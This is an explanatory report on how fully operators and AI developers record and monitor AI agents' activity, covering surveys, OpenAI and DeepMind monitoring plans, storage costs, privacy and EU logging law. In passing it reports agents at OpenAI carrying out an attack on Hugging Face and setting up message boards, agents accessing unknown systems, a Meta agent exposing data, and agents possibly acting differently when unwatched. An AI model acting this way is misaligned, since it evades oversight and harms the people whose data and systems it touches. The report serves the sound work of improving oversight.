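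### OpenAI's plan to monitor every agent with tools

In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in every workload where a model is connected to tools. By then it had extended this monitoring to evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its most advanced models, and to its employees' coding agents.

The plan also sets time limits. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June most directly, because it makes pausing the default. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

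Monitoring of this kind would also preserve activity that a container reset later wipes from the transcript, provided the monitor reads each step as it happens and keeps its own copy. To show that the monitoring covers all workloads with tools, OpenAI would need an independent list of those workloads. The August report gives neither such a list nor the percentage of workloads covered.

OpenAI also plans automated tests of whether its controls work as intended. If these included test events planted in randomly chosen evaluation runs, OpenAI could measure how often the monitoring raised an alert and how quickly someone stopped the run.

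## How much agent activity do operators record in practice, and what limits it?

The 2026 surveys of agent monitoring count people or organisations, not agent runs, so they can't show what share of agent activity has a usable record. They suggest that roughly a third of organisations with agents in production don't monitor them at all. AI developers have begun to define coverage more carefully, but a coverage percentage means little unless they also say which workloads it leaves out. Cost, review time, privacy and the number of companies involved limit what operators record, though cost probably limits it less than it first appears.

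### What the surveys asked

Four companies that sell monitoring software published surveys on the subject in 2026. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) summarises the largest, by New Relic. The others are Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), Dynatrace's *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026) and Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026). The New Relic figures of 44% and 38% below come from Under30CEO, a business website, and the Dynatrace figure comes from Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026).

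| Sponsor | Who answered | When | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | 2,575 IT and engineering staff | Published September 2026 | Their organisation monitors agentic systems | 44% |
| New Relic | The 278 of them in financial services | Published September 2026 | The same | 38% |
| Splunk, owned by Cisco | 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries | February to March 2026 | They are effective at seeing when AI invents facts | 58% |
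| Dynatrace | 919 senior leaders involved in agent projects at large companies | November to December 2025 | They rely on logs, metrics and traces to monitor agents | About half |
| Monte Carlo | 165 engineers and technical leads at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Early 2026 | They can easily trace a failure from end to end | 47% |

All four companies benefit if readers conclude that their own monitoring is inadequate. Outside research firms worked on at least three of the surveys, which makes careless fieldwork less likely, but a sponsor can still choose which answers to advertise. Respondents, however, have an incentive to overstate their monitoring, since few people like to admit that they don't know what their agents are doing.

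New Relic's 44% is a share of all the organisations surveyed, including those without agents. Young writes that "a full quarter" of organisations have agents in production with no monitoring. If every organisation that monitors agents also has some in production, then 44% + 25% = 69% have agents in production, and about 36% of those don't monitor them. If Young instead meant a quarter of the 75% of organisations left after excluding those that haven't deployed agents or don't plan to monitor them, the unmonitored share is about 30%.

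According to Under30CEO, 22% of financial firms run agents unmonitored. By the same calculation, that is 22/(38 + 22), or about 37%, of the financial firms with agents in production. Financial firms may therefore monitor their agents about as often as everyone else, and the lower share that monitor agents, 38%, may only mean that fewer of them have agents. With 278 respondents, chance also makes the 38% uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction.

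New Relic's figures from different years aren't directly comparable because its survey categories changed. In the *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025), 54% of organisations used "AI monitoring". The 2026 survey has separate figures for monitoring AI applications (47%) and agentic systems (44%). *$1.8 Million Per Hour* (2026), based on an earlier survey, reported that half of financial firms used AI monitoring, while the later figure for AI applications in finance is 42%. Monitoring may have declined, but the change in categories is a simpler explanation.

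According to Under30CEO, 77% of respondents to the 2026 survey expect to monitor agentic systems within a year, which would be a rapid improvement. These are intentions, and the respondents may have deployed many more agents by then.

Splunk's study, published on 20 October 2026, about seven months after its survey ended, deals mostly with the quality of agents' work. Cisco reports that 56% of respondents can't measure things like the quality of a model's responses. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, adds that 62% frequently use agents to find out why their systems broke, so many teams rely on diagnoses whose accuracy they can't measure. An organisation could have this problem even if it recorded every response.

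### Why "we monitor our agents" is not a coverage rate

The share of companies that say they monitor their agents can be much higher than the share of agent activity that is recorded. A company can truthfully say it monitors agents if it monitors only one of its ten, or if it records the start and finish of every run but nothing in between. A survey with one answer per organisation also gives a small fleet the same weight as a large one. If nine companies each make 100 agent runs a day and record all of them, while a tenth company makes 100,000 and records none, then 90% of the companies monitor their agents but less than 1% of the runs are recorded.

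In Monte Carlo's survey, 82% of senior engineering leaders said they had clear authority to intervene in their agents' work, but half of the leaders surveyed had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. Among engineers whose organisations had deployed agents quickly, the figure was 63%. These discovery figures count only the cases that somebody noticed, so an organisation with very poor records might report none.

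Monte Carlo's question about tracing a failure comes closest to measuring coverage, because an engineer can't trace a failure through records that don't exist. But an engineer who has traced three failures might call a system easy to trace without knowing that other runs sent no records. The 47% figure also comes from only 165 people, so its margin of error is about eight points either way.

None of these surveys shows that more monitoring leads to better results. Under30CEO's table shows that financial firms were less likely to monitor their AI applications and agents, yet these firms found problems in 35 minutes, compared with 41 across all sectors. Under30CEO still credits visibility for the shorter outages in finance.

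Calculating a coverage rate from a survey would require asking each organisation how many runs its launchers started last month, how many of those runs have a usable record, and where both numbers came from. Many respondents probably couldn't answer. The share who couldn't would also be useful to know, because their organisations can't tell whether their agent records are complete.

### What AI developers disclose

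In a plan published on 18 June, Google DeepMind (2026) describes using trusted AI systems as supervisors that constantly review a working agent's reasoning and actions and can block actions that look harmful. The company measures this monitoring by coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviours caught) and response time.

Reporting coverage and recall separately is clearly better than just claiming to "monitor" agents. If supervisors watch 90% of traffic (coverage) and catch 80% of the misaligned behaviour in it (recall), they catch 72% of all misaligned behaviour, assuming it is equally common in the unwatched 10%. It may well be more common there, especially if agents can tell when nobody is watching.

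Coverage in this sense measures how much of the traffic a supervisor reviews, not how much the company records. It can also be high when a whole workload is unmonitored. A developer that monitors all 1,000,000 daily model calls from its coding agents and none of the 50,000 from its safety evaluations can correctly report 95% coverage. OpenAI had a gap of this kind before July 2026 because its monitoring focused on employees' coding agents and left out research workloads.

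METR, an outside organization, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI monitored their most advanced models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used them. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, so it couldn't cover later events, such as the first message boards that agents set up at OpenAI in May.

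METR's *Featured Research* also lists a test, published in March 2026, in which METR tried to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In May, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Attacking a monitoring system can reveal behaviour it misses, but not how many agents run outside it.

METR's later estimate for the Hugging Face attack is the most useful example of how to report coverage, because readers can see what was counted. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to a recorded action and said which agents the estimate left out.

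OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more workloads, without stating what share it now covers. A useful disclosure from any developer might read: "Our schedulers started 1,200,000 agent runs in September, and our monitors reviewed 1,150,000 of them as they ran. The total excludes agents that employees started on their own laptops. An outside auditor compared that total with the model gateway's log." Readers could ask about the other 50,000 runs and the agents started on laptops.

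### The cost of storing and processing records

Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that logging everything an agent does would be impractical at scale. In their example of a bank that uses agents to sign up clients, a full log would contain every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents.

The amount of storage needed depends heavily on how the software records the text. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness typically sends it the whole conversation each time. If a run has *n* calls and each adds *s* tokens, the transcript has *ns* tokens, but a trace that stores the full input of every call holds about *sn*(*n* + 1)/2, because it saves the earlier text again with each call.

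The table shows the storage needed for 10,000 runs a day, with records kept for 180 days and an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Each run has 200 calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens at about four bytes per token.

| | Tokens per run | Storage per day | Storage after 180 days | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 400,000 | 16 GB | 2.9 TB | About $58 |
| Full input of every call | 40.2 million | 1.6 TB | 289 TB | About $5,800 |

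Storing each piece of text only once is therefore about a hundred times cheaper, and loses very little information if the harness also records when it shortens or rewrites the conversation. These prices cover only plain storage. Monitoring products that make every word searchable usually cost more, and images or large files would add to the total. Still, Srikumar and Nguyen's objection applies much more to careless logging than to keeping one compact transcript per run.

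Many organisations nonetheless find their telemetry expensive. Cisco reports that 57% of respondents to the Splunk survey said their telemetry had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. According to Pogorelec, half had received a surprise telemetry bill that year. These figures cover all telemetry, not just agents' records, but a team that receives a surprise bill may cut agent logs too.

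Analysing records as they arrive can cost more than storing them. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations and originally added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by applying a light check to everything and the expensive check only to what the light one flagged.

With this arrangement, the expensive full check is never run on behaviour that the light check misses. If the light check flags 90% of harmful behaviour and the full check confirms 95% of that, the pair catches about 86%. The saving is probably still worthwhile, provided the operator occasionally runs the full check on a random sample of unflagged traffic to measure how much harmful behaviour the light check misses.

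### Too little time, and no clear owner

The cost of human review is harder to reduce. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of 10,000 runs a day, the operator needs over 100 people working eight-hour days. Help Net Security reports that leaders in Dynatrace's survey said people verify more than two-thirds of agents' decisions. Nearly half of the teams also read messages between agents by hand. Most of the teams had only two to ten agent projects, though, and they probably could not verify the same share of decisions with thousands of runs a day.

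Automated alerts reduce how much people have to read, but people still have to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone noticed.

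Often nobody has clear responsibility for the alerts. In the Splunk survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not settled who is accountable for monitoring AI (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). For 42%, the main difficulty was that another team was responsible. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers would see a performance fault, while the security team would see something like an attack.

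When there are too few reviewers to read every record, it makes more sense to choose carefully which ones they read first than to record less. An operator can still open a saved transcript that nobody has read after a complaint.

### Privacy and secrets in transcripts

A transcript includes whatever the agent reads. If an agent opens a patient's file to book an appointment, the transcript may contain the diagnosis, and the hospital now has a second copy in a system that engineers can search. An agent that prints its settings while fixing a fault may put a working password into the log. Complete transcripts are therefore a valuable target for intruders.

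Srikumar and Nguyen say that privacy protections should be part of the record's format from the start, covering what is logged, who can read it and how long it is kept. This is good advice because private details are hard to remove once copies have reached several databases. But an operator who removes too much may be unable to investigate. If software deletes every email address from a transcript, the transcript no longer shows whether an agent wrote to the right customer.

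One solution is to replace each address with a code made from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that an agent wrote to one person 40 times, or check whether a known address appears in the log, without making every address readable. If the code were made without a key, anyone could run a list of likely addresses through the same function and compare the results. This method works well for short, exact values like account numbers but badly for free text, where the details described may be enough to identify a person.

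Operators can also store the sensitive text separately, encrypt it and require two people to approve access. A fleet-wide count doesn't need the text, so most staff would never have to open it.

### When several companies hold the evidence

Even an operator with enough money can't log what happens inside another company's systems. The bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's example might use a model from one provider, an identity check from another and credit histories from a third. They note that the resulting data is spread across companies that don't share it.

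Gaps compound across organizations as they do across the stages of coverage. If the bank and its three suppliers each have a usable record for 98% of clients, and their losses are unrelated, only about 92% of clients have all four records.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. That would make records easier to compare, but companies would also need to exchange an identifier for each run, and the bank would need a right to see its suppliers' records. The bank can ask for both in its contracts now, without waiting for an industry-wide format.

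### A short ledger for every run

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that organisations match monitoring to risk, so that an agent summarising meeting notes is monitored less than one running compliance checks on loan applications. They compare current practice to a hospital that decides which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They also suggest recording meaningful events instead of every reasoning step. Network engineers made a similar change when they began logging only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand.

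They also answer a possible objection that operators should restrict agents instead of watching them. They argue that restrictions alone work only for failures that someone predicted. This is right, but their proposal has the same weakness, because an operator has to predict which deployments are risky. An agent that summarises notes seems harmless until a note contains hidden instructions from an attacker. OpenAI's evaluation agents, which carried out the July attack, also received less monitoring of their reasoning than its coding agents.

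A sensible compromise is to record every run in a small ledger and keep full transcripts of only some. For each run, the ledger would list an identifier, the agent's version, who or what started it, its start and finish times, and whether a transcript exists. Each tool call would add one line with the time, tool, destination and outcome. If each run needs 1,000 bytes plus 100 for each of 200 calls, 10,000 runs a day would produce 210 MB a day, or about 38 GB over 180 days. That is about 1.3% of the space even the compact transcripts would need.

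| Question after an incident | Can the ledger answer it? | Can the transcripts answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents ran, and which versions? | Yes | Only for runs with a transcript |
| Which runs have no transcript? | Yes | No |
| Which agents wrote to this folder? | Yes, if it lists exact destinations | Only for runs with a transcript |
| What did they write? | No | Usually |
| Why did they do it? | No | Sometimes, if the operator kept the reasoning |

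The Hugging Face case gives some support for this design, because searching for the message board's address found far more of the agents involved than searching for signs of the attack. A ledger of exact destinations would have allowed the same search even for agents with no transcript. Recording only the server's name would have been much less useful, because agents also had legitimate reasons to contact that server.

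The compromise also has drawbacks. A list of destinations can reveal a lot about an employee or a customer, even without message text. Operators also can't tell from it that an agent misunderstood its task, since a payment to the wrong person looks like any other payment. And the ledger is complete only if something other than the agent writes it, such as the launcher and the gateway, and if no agent can start without them.

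The operator then has to choose which transcripts to keep. Keeping only those from risky deployments again requires the operator to predict risk, so some should be chosen at random. The operator can do better still by keeping every transcript for a short time and deleting most of them later, when it knows more. In the storage example, 30 days of compact transcripts take up 480 GB. OpenAI linked its agents to the July attack a week after it ended, so a 30-day rule would have left time to stop the deletion. A 30-day rule would not have helped customers with the gap in Copilot's audit log, which Microsoft fixed a year after a researcher first described it in public.

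### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, as Srikumar and Nguyen mention. Three of its articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** says that a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to record events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, and to monitoring how it works in use.
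- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise.
- **Article 26** places a similar duty to keep logs on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

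None of these articles requires proof that the log is complete. Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and the other two require companies to keep the logs they have. A deployer that deletes its logs after a month would break the retention rule. But if a full queue drops 5% of events before they are stored, the deployer could keep the other 95% for six months without learning about the loss. A regulator might argue that such a system lacks the traceability Article 12 is meant to ensure.

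Even a careful operator could delete a high-risk system's logs slightly too early by relying on Microsoft's default retention period of 180 days, because the six-month minimum is between 181 and 184 days.

Many fleets will fall outside these rules. The Act's list includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so some of the bank's agents could be covered, but an ordinary coding agent usually isn't. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have required logs from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

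The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A common standard could make logs from different companies easier to compare. To help reveal missing entries, it would also have to require operators to compare the number of log entries with an outside count and report the difference.
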